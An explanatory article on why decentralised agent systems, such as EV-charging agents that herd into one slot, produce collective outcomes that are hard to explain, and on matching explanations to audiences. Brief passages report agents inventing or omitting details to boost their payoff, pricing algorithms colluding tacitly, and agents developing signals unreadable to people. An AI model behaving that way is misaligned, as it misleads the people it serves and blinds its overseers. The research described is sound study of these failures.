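# Explaining the collective decisions of decentralised agent systems

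## What a decentralised collective decision is

A decentralised collective decision is a result that many computer programs produce together while each decides only for itself. Programs that charge electric cars, route vehicles, steer drones or trade shares can all work this way. Each program makes a small decision, such as when to charge one car. Together, these decisions determine a larger result that nobody chose, such as when a neighbourhood's demand for power peaks, which road fills up or the price of a share. When the result does harm, people still want to know why it happened, and a research field has developed to explain it.

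The basic unit is the agent, a program that observes part of its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal, often on behalf of a person. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings describe an agent that learns when an electric-car driver usually leaves home and how much energy the car uses, then buys power without sharing those habits with a central planner. They call this approach citizen-centric. Some definitions are stricter, such as the one in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), which also requires an agent to use feedback from the world to adapt how it chooses. The looser definition is more useful because it includes a charger that applies one fixed rule to new prices every night, which can help to overload a transformer even though it never adapts.

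In a decentralised system, the agents choose on local information, and no single component sets or sees the whole outcome. Local information means an agent's own needs plus whatever signals reach it, such as a posted price, but not what the other agents are about to do. A system can have many agents without being decentralised. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) surveys groups of agents in which an orchestrator assigns the roles and coordinates the work. Someone who wants to know why such a group acted as it did can at least start with the orchestrator.

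The collective decision is the joint outcome of the agents' choices, whether or not anyone intended it. In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues distinguish groups that form a joint intention, such as a committee, from aggregates, whose members act individually and share only a label, such as the students in a classroom. A committee's intentions can explain what it did, but the explanation for an aggregate has to be a causal history of what led its members to act as they did. Twenty households that happen to share a transformer are an aggregate, so they have no shared aim that could explain their joint outcome.

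Besides power grids, Ramchurn and colleagues discuss autonomous vehicles competing for space at a junction and drones that plan food deliveries alongside human operators after a disaster. Collective decisions also arise in markets. Trading programs with similar training can all react to a recovery in the same way, and the market may then swing back and forth.

Since 2025, decentralised systems have included groups of language-model agents. Each agent consists of a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) and a "harness", which is ordinary code that repeatedly calls the model, runs tools for it and tracks the task. Some of these agents have no orchestrator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in January 2026. Agents built on it could check their users in for flights, handle customer service and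 manage personal accounts across the open web, with no predefined list of whom they were allowed to deal with. Some agents also register themselves in directories where other agents can find them.

### Twenty cars and one transformer

An invented example shows how such a system can go wrong. Twenty households share one transformer, the device that steps power down from the grid to their street. Each household has an electric car and an agent that books one of four charging slots every night. The transformer can charge eight cars per slot, so there are thirty-two places for twenty cars. A slot's price rises with the number of cars in it. Every day, each agent checks how full the slots were the day before and switches to the least crowded one, which was also the cheapest. If slots tie, it takes the earliest.

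On day 0 the slots hold 8, 6, 4 and 2 cars. Slot 1 is full, but no slot is over the limit. Slot 4 was the least crowded, so on day 1 all twenty agents book it. That leaves slots 1, 2 and 3 tied at zero, and on day 2 all twenty book slot 1.

| Day | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Cars over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
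| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

From day 2 onwards the cars alternate between slots 1 and 2, and nobody uses the other two again.

None of the agents malfunctioned. If the agent for one of the eight cars in slot 1 on day 0 had moved alone to slot 4, its car would have shared the slot with two others instead of seven, at a lower price. A car in slot 3 would also have gained a little, sharing with two others instead of three. The rule benefits any single agent as long as the others stay put. But eighteen agents moved at once (the other two were already in slot 4), and all twenty cars ended up in slot 4 at the highest price. The agents overloaded the transformer and also missed their own goal.

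A better arrangement was available throughout. With five cars in each slot, the transformer is below its limit, and no agent could do better by switching, because its new slot would then hold six. But the agents' rule could not have kept them there, because an even split is a four-way tie and ties go to the earliest slot, so the next day all twenty would book slot 1. The starting numbers don't matter, because agents that apply the same rule to the same figures get the same answer. Picking slots at random would work far better, though some slot would still go over the limit on about one night in six, usually by a car or two.

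*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) considers people who want to spend Thursday night at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, but only if it is not crowded. If they all expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is crowded, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. Any forecast they all share therefore turns out wrong, so their expectations must differ. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised the problem in 1997 into the Minority Game, in which the players on the less crowded side win.

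Something similar happens in simulations of real power networks. Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, modelled a rural German feeder, the local network behind one transformer, with 99 connection points. They gave 30% of these an electric car and 30% a heat pump. Each device minimised its own cost against the same prices, without information about the others. The devices drew full power in the same cheapest quarter-hours, and the winter peak reached 253% of the transformer's rating. When the same cars made the same trips but started charging at random times, and the heat pumps ignored the price, the peak was 78.5%. Heat pumps account for much of the difference; with cars alone, the two peaks were 143% and 69%. When a single program scheduled every device to keep the peak low, it was 37.9%, the same as with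 no cars or heat pumps. As in the invented street, a schedule that avoided the overload existed, but the devices did not reach it by choosing separately.

Hein and colleagues fix the prices in advance. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, Hirth (2026) argues that this assumption, made in 34 of the 38 simulation studies reviewed, exaggerates the problem. In a real market, a large fleet that charges in the cheapest hour raises the price of that hour, so some of the charging moves to other hours. Hirth simulated 100 households, half of them with a car that charges by price. The local peak rose by 260% beyond what the extra electricity use alone would explain when prices were fixed, but by only 5% when prices responded to the charging.

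Prices respond in the twenty-household example too, but the agents act on them a day late. Hirth's result depends on electricity retailers correctly predicting how their customers' cars will react, and Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not. The correction also works through national prices, so it gives little protection to a street where far more people own electric cars than elsewhere. The example is a fair model of such a street, but not of a whole country's fleet.

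### In what sense the overload is emergent

The overload is an emergent outcome, a system-wide result that arises from interaction between agents and that nobody could infer from any one agent's rules. The rule "Book the slot that was least crowded yesterday" does not mention transformers, and a lone agent could follow it for years without causing problems.

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau distinguishes three kinds of emergence. Nominal emergence, the weakest, covers any kind of property that a whole can have but its parts cannot, such as twenty cars being a crowd. Strong emergence, the most demanding, gives the whole causal powers that no facts about the parts could explain. Bedau finds no evidence that it plays any role in contemporary science. Weak emergence lies between the two. The behaviour of the whole follows entirely from the parts and their interactions,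 but in such a complex way that it can be worked out only by simulating the system step by step.

The charging example barely meets that last standard. Because the agents follow identical rules and see identical figures, we can predict that they will herd without running a simulation, and Bedau would class such a result as merely "resultant". We can no longer predict the outcome this way once the agents differ in their rules, their memories or the signals that reach them. Bedau's account is useful for explanation because, under it, a weakly emergent outcome still has a complete causal story at the level of the agents, however long.

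### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Woodgate and colleagues distinguish between transparency, interpretability and explanation, terms that people often use interchangeably when discussing such systems. Transparency is the availability of truthful, relevant information to an observer. Interpretability is the extent to which that information helps a particular observer understand or predict the system, so it depends on the observer as well as the system. An explanation is an act of communication in which someone gives someone else reasons for what happened.

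If the grid company publishes the agents' rule, every booking and every price, the charging system is transparent. A resident may not understand the file's hundred bookings over five days, while a grid engineer could see within a minute that the agents were herding, so the same file can be interpretable to the engineer but not to the resident. The resident gets an explanation only when someone, such as the engineer, tells them, "Your car was in the crowded slot because all twenty agents saw the same figures and picked the same slot."

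Publishing the file does not explain the decision. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) write in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* that disclosure leaves the user to reach an understanding, whereas an explanation is made for a particular audience. In the system described in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026), for example, agents propose patches wherever a numerical "pressure" score is high. A record of the process shows which agent changed which region and how far the score fell, but not why the agent chose that patch over another. The paper calls this "mechanistically transparent but causally opaque" and accepts it for jobs such as code formatting, where people can easily check the result.

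Authors use "transparent" and "interpretable" in different ways, so it helps to check what a given author means. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) calls on designers to make health-care and rescue systems "transparent, and not merely interpretable", which treats transparency as the harder standard.

It also matters who receives the information. Woodgate and colleagues warn that when agents serve only their own interests, giving more of them more information can make the overall result worse. They cite traffic research by Arnott and colleagues, in which every driver in a queue learns of an extra road, many switch to it, and everyone's delay can grow. The charging agents have the same problem because they all react to yesterday's slot counts. If they had not received those counts and each had kept its day 0 slot, the transformer would never have gone over its limit. Opening the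 records to residents and engineers is a separate choice from giving them to the agents, and only giving them to the agents can cause this crowding.

### From single models to many agents

For most of its history, explanation research dealt with one system at a time. Beyer and colleagues trace the idea to 1994, when researchers built a flight simulation agent that could explain itself, and the term "explainable AI" to 2004. Two well-known methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), explain a single model's predictions by analysing how its outputs depend on its inputs. Research on systems that act also began with single agents, which Hayes and Shah answered questions about in 2017. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019), in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, proposed explanation among many agents as a research direction of its own, and Boggess, Kraus and Feng took up centrally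 controlled groups in 2022. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, explained one agent's decisions in the presence of many others by simulating what would have happened under different conditions. Work on decentralised groups came later. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) adapts the question-and-answer approach to agents that each see only part of the scene, and *MACIE* (2025) tries to attribute shares of a collective outcome to individual agents. Zhu and colleagues now want explanation to cover the whole system, from how goals are formed to how outcomes are evaluated. But when Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 studies related to systems that explain themselves, they found that most of the approaches were still concepts, with few working implementations and no agreed way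 to evaluate them.

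## Why the outcome is hard to explain

The engineer in the charging example can explain the overload in one sentence because all twenty agents follow the same rule and react to the same figures. Few real systems are that uniform. Even in this example, some reasonable questions are much harder to answer, such as why the agents made the exact bookings they did, or what they were collectively trying to do.

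### The number of possible outcomes

Each of the twenty agents picks one of four slots, so a single night has 4^20 possible joint choices, or about 1.1 trillion, and one more car would multiply that total by four. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the joint actions of any multi-agent system in the same way, as the product of the agents' individual options.

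The number of possible outcomes matters because people usually want an explanation that compares what happened with what could have happened instead. If a resident asks why their car charged in slot 4, there are only three alternatives to rule out, but if they ask why the whole street booked as it did, there are over a trillion. About 920 billion of these would have kept the transformer within its limit, which is too many for anyone to explain why each one didn't happen. As the number of possible outcomes grows, so does the computation needed to divide responsibility exactly among the agents.

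A coarser question has fewer possible answers. If we count the cars in each slot and ignore which car is which, only 1,771 patterns remain, and 375 of them are within the limit. If we ask only whether the transformer went over its limit, there are two possible answers, and herding explains why it did. But a coarse question can group events with different causes. Twenty cars in slot 4 because of a shared rule and nine cars in slot 2 because of unlucky random picks both count as an overload, but they need different explanations and remedies.

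### Feedback

The agents respond to prices and slot counts that their own choices produce, so an explanation of those choices can become circular. For example, they all left slot 4 on day 2 because it was crowded, and it was crowded because they had all booked it. To avoid this, an explanation has to state the day of each step. The counts from day 0 led to the bookings on day 1, which produced the counts that led to the bookings on day 2.

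Feedback also complicates the usual test for a cause, which is to change one thing and see what else changes. Suppose one agent had stayed in slot 1 on day 1 while the other nineteen cars charged in slot 4. Slots 2 and 3 would then have tied as the emptiest, so on day 2 all twenty agents would have booked slot 2 instead of slot 1. From then on, every car would have been in the opposite slot from the one it actually used, but the transformer would still have been twelve cars over its limit every night. That one agent's choice on day 1 therefore helps to explain which slot was overloaded on any later night, but not why there was an overload at all.

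### Partial information

On day 1, each agent has the previous day's counts, its own rule and its own booking. It has no information about the eight-car limit or the other nineteen agents' rule. The grid company can measure the transformer's load but may never have seen the agents' code. The software company knows the code but may not know which of its customers share a transformer. The engineer's one-sentence explanation combines facts from all of these sources, so someone has to bring the records together first.

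Some of this information is missing on purpose. A charging agent that keeps its owner's habits private also keeps them from anyone who later tries to explain the street's bookings. Other information exists but does not reach the agent that needs it. In *Designing comprehensible self-organising systems*, Höning and La Poutré (2010) give the example of an electronic sign on a Dutch motorway that lowers the speed limit because of congestion elsewhere, but does not have exact information about the problems there. They suggest it could at least show drivers an average congestion figure based on signals from other locations. That would tell drivers why they have to slow down, though not what caused the congestion.

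An explanation also has to give its recipient the information they lack, and an agent with partial information may not be able to work out what that is. The description of RTG CAUSE's doctoral project *Operational Explanations Resolving Emergent Conflicts for Partially Informed SoCPS Agents* says there has been "astonishingly little research" on this problem. It calls detecting conflicts in such agents' joint behaviour, and producing explanations that resolve them, "hard and mostly unsolved".

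Agents can also pass on bad information. In some of the workflows that Huang and colleagues simulated, each agent saw only the output of the agent before it. An agent with private information could leave out or invent details to improve its own payoff, and later agents acted on the false report. The coordination looked successful, so an explanation based only on the messages would have repeated the false details.

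### A group verdict without group reasons

A group can reach a verdict that its own stated views do not support, even if each member's views are consistent. A committee may therefore be unable to give the reasons people expect for its decision.

Suppose three agents oversee the transformer and vote on whether to delay tonight's charging. They agree that they should delay it if and only if the transformer is close to its limit (p) and the cars can wait until morning (q).

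| | p: close to the limit | q: cars can wait | p and q: delay charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group votes against delaying, although a majority thinks the transformer has no room to spare and a majority thinks the cars can wait. If a resident asks why, the group therefore cannot answer that the transformer had room or that the cars were needed sooner. The votes and the majority rule fully explain how the group reached the verdict, but the group has no coherent set of reasons for it.

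A group's majority judgments on the premises of an argument can conflict with its majority judgment on the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. It generalises a problem that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges, where the outcome could depend on whether the judges voted on the verdict or on each legal issue separately. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. A majority accepts each of the three premises in favour, yet all three oppose the sacrifice.

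Majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can meet all three of these conditions and always produce a rational set of group judgments:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure accepts any combination of individual views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

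A set of judgments is rational here if it is complete (for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation), consistent (the group never accepts both) and deductively closed (the group accepts everything that follows from the propositions it accepts).

The example of the three agents shows why the proof works. Two agents accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept "both", since it has rejected "not both". But "both" implies p, which it has also rejected.

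A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements, and its choice affects how it can later explain its decision. It can give up systematicity by voting only on p and q and letting those results settle the conclusion. The three agents would then delay charging and could give clear reasons, although two of them opposed the delay. The members would also have to agree on which propositions count as premises. If the group lets one member decide, it gives up anonymity, and the reasons are that member's. It can also give up completeness by accepting only propositions with very high support. With three propositions, consistency is guaranteed only if the threshold is more than two-thirds. For three agents that means unanimity, so this group would have no view on any of the propositions. The two remaining options are to tolerate contradictions or to ignore what follows from the group's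 own judgments, but List and Pettit doubt that such judgments could guide action.

The last option is to give up universal domain by bringing the members' views closer together before they vote. If the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those in favour are all on one side and those against are all on the other, majority voting gives consistent results. With an odd number of members, the group adopts the views of the member in the middle. Discussion might produce this alignment, but recent experiments with language-model agents suggest that it can also destroy the reasons an explanation would need. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents discussed ethical questions and news stories, and up to 72% of the facts critical to the issue disappeared from the discussion as the agents' positions converged.

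The agreement may also be misleading. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, recorded the private judgments of agents built on nine models, then gave them ambiguous signals about what the others thought. Accuracy fell by up to 47.8 percentage points between the private judgments and the public decisions, and some groups that had been right in private were wrong in public. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked inside the models when an agent gave in to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models, the researchers could still detect the premise behind the agent's original answer. That does not prove the agent still "believed" the premise, since strengthening it inside the model restored the original answer only in the Qwen models. But agreement among the agents is a weak explanation unless someone has also checked what each of them concluded alone.

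The twenty charging agents do not even vote, and as a group they have no shared aim. In an interview by Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, List says that an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on the environment in pursuit of them. A suitably organised company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a public space does not, even if it has emergent properties. The street is like the crowd, since nothing represents its total load or aims for a particular level. List also warns of "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can trace a harm to any particular person's actions. Corporate liability can fill such a gap when a company causes the harm, but the street has no legal person to hold liable.

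### Two scenarios from Fraunhofer FOKUS

In larger systems these difficulties occur together. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes a hypothetical smart grid run by agents at every level. Agents in household appliances respond to prices, and a home energy manager buys and sells the household's power. "Virtual power plants" pool the capacity of many homes and sell it on the wholesale market. Above them, other agents forecast demand, manage congestion and trade across borders.

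The first danger in the scenario is herding. An optimistic forecast for renewable energy leads several trading bots to buy, and the price rises slightly. Programs that follow price trends then buy too, the trade press reports the rise, and more buyers arrive. Eventually the price has little to do with the cost of generating electricity, and a power-plant failure or a wave of selling can make it crash. Someone looking for a cause as large as the crash would not find one, because the chain of events began with a minor forecast.

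Prices can also rise without a bubble. One company's pricing algorithm tries a slightly higher price, and a competitor's algorithm learns that it earns more by matching the increase than by undercutting it. The two can push prices up together without communicating, so an investigator will find no agreement between them. Darius and colleagues cite a simulation of competing car-charging companies by Paudel and Das, which scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of tacit collusion. They interpret this as moderate collusion.

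The market becomes even harder to follow when agents with different strategies interact. Some follow trends, others bet against them, and a third group sends false signals to profit from the trend-followers. Bubbles of different sizes keep forming and collapsing, and tiny differences at the start can lead to very different prices later. Agents that learn to coordinate may also develop their own signals, which are efficient but unreadable to people. People could not then tell from a complete record of the messages why the agents acted as they did. Because the signals keep changing, it is also hard to tell a fault or an attack from normal behaviour.

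The second scenario concerns social welfare. An agent treats some people worse because of a proxy for a protected characteristic, such as a postcode that correlates with ethnicity. Other agents adopt its judgment, and the same people are repeatedly refused support. In effect, these people have a low social score, although nobody designed a scoring system. If they ask which rule counted against them, there may be no written rule to cite.

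Both scenarios are thought experiments. Darius and colleagues know of no multi-agent systems in use in welfare, so they draw on simpler automated systems such as SyRI in the Netherlands. They do not claim that mature trading agents would follow a trend forever. The scenarios help show what an investigator would need to know, but they cannot be used to estimate how often such failures will happen.

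### Unpredictable outcomes can still have explanations

Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as something that arises through the interaction of components and that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of single components. Their definition therefore still allows for explanations that include the interaction. They describe tacit collusion as "explainable in principle", although its detailed course is unpredictable.

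*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) illustrates the concept with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, grows into a sprawling, changing pattern, and as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out what it would become was to run the game. Once someone has run the game, though, the rule explains why each cell lived or died at each step.

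Similarly, if the street's agents pick slots at random, nobody can predict on Monday that nine cars will pick slot 2 on Tuesday. On Wednesday, an engineer can still explain the overload by pointing out that random picks sometimes put too many cars in one slot. People can also predict an outcome without being able to explain it. Under the original rule, a neighbour who notices that the load alternates between slots 1 and 2 can correctly predict tomorrow's overload without knowing that the agents exist.

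Even prediction may be possible if we ask for less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied 256 simple systems, each a row of cells that update according to their neighbours. For 240 of them, they found a rule that correctly predicts blocks of cells without tracking every cell. One system that looked random became simple once they recorded only whether three cells in a row were all "on". But a coarse description can be accurate and still leave out what people want to know. One of the 240 systems is proven to have no shortcut for predicting it in full detail, and the simple rule they found for it predicts only that a certain five-cell pattern will never appear after the start.

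A simulation may also be a poor explanation. Bedau warns that it can contain so much accidental detail that nobody can understand how it works, and that it can hide a simpler explanation of the whole. Replaying the street's hundred bookings reproduces the overload exactly, but the engineer's one-sentence explanation is better and also applies to other streets.

Only strong emergence would rule out an explanation in terms of the parts and their interactions. According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), scientists who use the word "emergence" almost always mean the weak kind. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) adds that calling something "strongly emergent" today may only reflect a lack of understanding. Nothing about software agents suggests strong emergence, since people can inspect and rerun their code, at least in principle.

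In practice, explaining an outcome may still be impossible. If nobody recorded the agents' random choices, their messages or the version of the model they were using, the actual history may be lost, and a rerun may produce a different result. There may also be no answer to what reasons the group had, as the example of the three voting agents showed. Emergent outcomes can therefore be explained in principle by their causes, but not always by a group's reasons.

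### Designing systems that are easier to explain

Designers can reduce some of these difficulties. Höning and La Poutré propose three measures of how comprehensible a self-organising system is to its users. In an electricity market, stability means that prices vary little. Learnability is how well a consumer's own demand predicts the price they are offered. Engageability is how much the price falls when the consumer uses less.

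The simulated market used to test these measures had 24 consumers, whose demand peaked every morning and evening. Higher demand raised the supply price. Some consumers were flexible, and when the price was high they moved 40% of their demand to the night. The simulation varied the number of flexible consumers and how far the retailer could let prices move.

No setting was best on all three measures. Fixed prices were the most stable but the hardest to learn from, because they did not respond to what consumers did. When prices could move more, consumers could see the connection between demand and price, especially if few of them were flexible. Engageability was highest when prices could move a lot and nearly all consumers were flexible. A lone flexible consumer gained little, because the other 23 kept the price high and the retailer charged everyone the same price. The consumers were simulated,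 so the results show what someone could work out from the prices but not what real customers would understand.

Another option is a hierarchy, where an explanation can follow the chain of delegation. For example, a manager gave a task to a particular worker because a certain condition held. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* compares a hierarchy with its own method, in which agents follow the "pressure" score and nobody assigns tasks. Language-model agents had to schedule meetings in a limited number of rooms, with 270 trials for each method. The pressure method solved 48.5% of the problems, and the hierarchy solved 1.5%.

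Much of the gap comes from the way this particular hierarchy worked, so it probably overstates how much performance must be given up for clearer explanations. The manager always chose the part of the schedule with the worst score. If the worker failed to improve it, it was still the worst, so the manager chose it again. In 180 of the 270 trials, the hierarchy made no successful changes. A manager that moved on after a few failures might have done far better. The task also suited the pressure method, because fixing one time block rarely caused problems in another. The pressure method also used about sixteen times as many tokens (the small units of text that language models process) per trial.

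The hierarchy's failure was at least easy to explain, because its record would show the manager repeatedly assigning the same hopeless task. But a record of delegation shows only who asked for what. If the manager is a language model, its reasons for an assignment may be as hard to determine as any worker's.

The paper still recommends a hierarchy where people are owed a justification, where regulations require a definite assignment of tasks, or where the work needs an overall plan. For regulated uses of the pressure method, it recommends logging which agent proposed each change, the pressure score at the time, and whether the change passed the system's checks. An investigator could then at least trace a bad change to an agent and to the score that prompted it.

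## Working out who needs the explanation and at what level

People ask "Why did the transformer overload?" for different reasons. A grid engineer may be deciding whether to stop publishing slot counts, while a driver may be deciding whether to keep using the charging agent. The first step is therefore to find out who is asking, what they want to know and what they will decide with the answer. An explanation that has no bearing on that decision is probably the wrong one, even if it is accurate.

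| Who asks | Typical question | Decision that depends on the answer | Level that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the grid company) | Why did all twenty cars end up in slot 4 on day 1, and will it happen again? | Whether to withhold the slot counts or cap the bookings | System |
| Policymaker or regulator | Could this happen on any street that uses this software? | Whether to require some randomness in charging agents | System |
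| Affected person | Did my household come off worse than the others? | Whether to complain | System, with results for each household |
| Person the agent acts for | Why did my agent book slot 4? | Whether to keep the agent or change its settings | Agent |
| Developer | Did the agents follow their rule, and was it a good rule? | Whether to fix the code or replace the rule | Agent, then system |

One person can have several of these roles. A driver who paid the highest price on day 1 might ask both "Why did my agent book slot 4?" and "Did I come off worse than the others?" The agent's own records are enough to answer the first question. The answer to the second is no, because all twenty cars charged in the same slot at the same price, but one agent's records wouldn't show that.

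Woodgate and colleagues list four human audiences for explanations of multi-agent systems. End users apply the system's decisions and want reasons to trust them. Affected users want to know whether the system treated them fairly and what they could change to get a different result. Regulators want to check that decisions are safe and efficient, and system builders want to know whether the system works as expected and how to improve it. Operators are not listed separately, but they would probably count as builders, a group that includes whoever deploys the system. On the street it is better to separate operators from builders, because the grid company can change the published counts but not the agents' code, and the software company can change the code but not the transformer's limit.

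Requests also differ along what Woodgate and colleagues call the epistemic, functional, social and temporal dimensions. The epistemic dimension is the observer's standpoint, such as whether they see the whole system or one interaction, and from inside or outside. The functional dimension covers the system's properties and how it makes decisions. The social dimension covers which individuals or groups are involved, and the temporal dimension covers whether the question is about the past, present or future. The regulator's question in the table is about many streets and the future, so a history of day 1 would not answer it unless it also explained the conditions under which agents herd.

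How much time the reader has also matters. An operator whose transformer is overheating needs a short message, such as "All twenty agents have booked slot 2 tonight", and can read about the booking rule the next day.

### The usual division of labour

Operators and policymakers usually get system-level explanations, while individuals get agent-level explanations to build their trust. One reason is that these groups can change different things. The grid company can act on an explanation of how the published counts cause herding. A driver cannot change the counts but can switch the agent off or tell it that the car must be ready by six in the morning.

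Twenty agent-level explanations would also make a poor report for the grid company. All twenty would give the same reason, that slot 4 had been the least crowded, and the company would have to work out why that caused an overload. If the explanations also included when each driver needed their car, the company would learn about twenty households' habits unnecessarily.

Individuals and institutions also need to trust different things about a system. In *Artificial Intelligence for Collective Intelligence*, Bullock, Ajmeri and colleagues (2024) set out the research strategy of a UK hub that studies how AI could help large groups of people act together. They argue that individuals must be able to trust the system with their data and trust its guidance. Institutions must be able to trust that its aggregated findings are reliable, and that it will not damage their reputation by putting users at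 a disadvantage or at risk.

The strategy does not specify which explanations each group should get, but its distinction fits the usual approach quite well. A driver advised to "charge in slot 4 tonight" will want to know why, while a grid company that relies on a forecast of the street's load will want to know how the agents' choices add up to that load. Only experiments can show whether agent-level explanations increase trust.

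The match between audience and level is imperfect, though. An institution that worries about disadvantaging some users needs more detail than totals provide, and an individual may need to know about other people. Bullock and colleagues point out that an agent usually serves its own user, even though its advice can affect everyone else, and they want agents to communicate those wider effects. If a charging agent had told its driver, "Slot 4 looks cheapest, but nineteen other agents have the same information", the driver would have had good reason to doubt the advice.

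### Cases that need the other level

Operators sometimes need an agent-level explanation. Suppose the software company permanently assigns each agent the slot it had on day 0, so slot 1 always holds eight cars, exactly its limit. One night, a ninth car charges there. The system-level explanation is that slot 1 had no spare room and another car arrived. That might persuade the grid company to leave a margin in future, but to fix the fault it also needs to know which agent moved and why. The agent's log might show that an update deleted its slot assignment, so it defaulted to the earliest slot.

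Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2025), in *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, built a tool that could help with such a search. For each decision, the tool records what triggered it, what the agent believed, which criteria the agent applied and what it did, with a reference to the written requirement behind those criteria. Their example is an agent that has to get coffee from a kitchen, an office or a shop. If someone asks why the agent chose the kitchen, the tool lists its relevant beliefs (a staff card was available, it had no money and Ann was not in her office) and cites the requirement that allows the kitchen when there is a staff card. The tool also monitors decisions as the system runs, and it detected a range of errors the researchers had planted.

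In the original charging example, a check like this would find nothing wrong, because every agent followed its rule. That result would still help the operator, who could rule out a faulty agent and look instead at the rule itself or the information the agents receive.

A household that suspects unfair treatment has the opposite problem. Suppose the grid company prevents overloads by closing each slot once it has eight cars, and lets the agents book one at a time in order of account number. Everyone wants to charge as early as possible, so accounts 1 to 8 always get slot 1, accounts 9 to 16 get slot 2, and accounts 17 to 20 get slot 3. If the driver with account 20 asks why their car always charges late, the agent-level explanation is that slots 1 and 2 were full. This is true every night, but it leaves out the booking order. To judge whether the system is fair, the driver needs to know how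 it treats the other households and what puts them ahead.

Some system-level explanations would not help this driver. The company could truthfully report that the transformer had stayed within its limit all year, or that the average car charged only 0.8 slots later than the earliest one. Bullock and colleagues warn that machine learning tends to capture what is typical of a population and can miss the outliers, who are often most in need of support. A simple average can miss them too. Answering a question about fairness requires results for each household, or at least for each group of households that might be at a disadvantage.

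The driver may also want to know what would get them an earlier slot. Drawing a new booking order at random every night would help, but changing their agent's settings would not.

These cases suggest that the right level of explanation depends more on the comparison in the question than on who asks it. An agent's records show whether it did what it was supposed to do. The answer has to cover the system if the question compares several households, or the actual outcome with a different arrangement for the whole street.

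### Choosing the vocabulary

Even when a question clearly concerns one agent, the answer can be too technical for the person who asked. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) proposes three levels of explanation: an implementation level for developers, a design level for software designers, and a domain level for end users. Each level describes the same behaviour in a different vocabulary, so choosing a level is separate from choosing whether to explain an agent or the system.

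BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, a way of building an agent around the information it has (beliefs), the results it is meant to achieve (desires) and the course of action it has committed to (intentions). A BDI charging agent might have the belief that slot 4 held two cars yesterday, the desire to charge the car cheaply, and the intention to book slot 4.

Yan and colleagues illustrate the levels with a household robot that refuses to bring its owner another beer. The owner learns that the request could not be met within the daily limit. A designer learns that the robot could not achieve its goal and formed an intention to handle the failure, using a plan called "too_much_beer". A developer can read a list of twelve events from the program's run, including each message and the plan it selected.

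To produce these explanations, the software logs what happens as the agent runs, then turns the log into a "narrative", a sequence of sentences in the vocabulary of one level. When a user asks about an event, the software explains it by listing the earlier events in that narrative that caused it. Formally, each level has a set of events *E* and a function *ρ* that maps each event to the events that explain it. Every level above the lowest also has a function *b* that maps each event to the lower-level events it stands for.

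Every higher-level event must stand for at least one event below it, and the explanations at different levels must agree. If a designer reads that event X explains event Y, the logged events behind X must also explain the logged events behind Y. This should prevent the software from giving users a simple explanation that the log does not support. It would not catch a mistake in *ρ* repeated at every level.

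The prototype covers only the implementation and design levels. The domain level would require someone to supply knowledge about the task, for example by writing out the situations the system should handle. The prototype therefore cannot yet serve drivers, who are the least likely to understand the other two levels.

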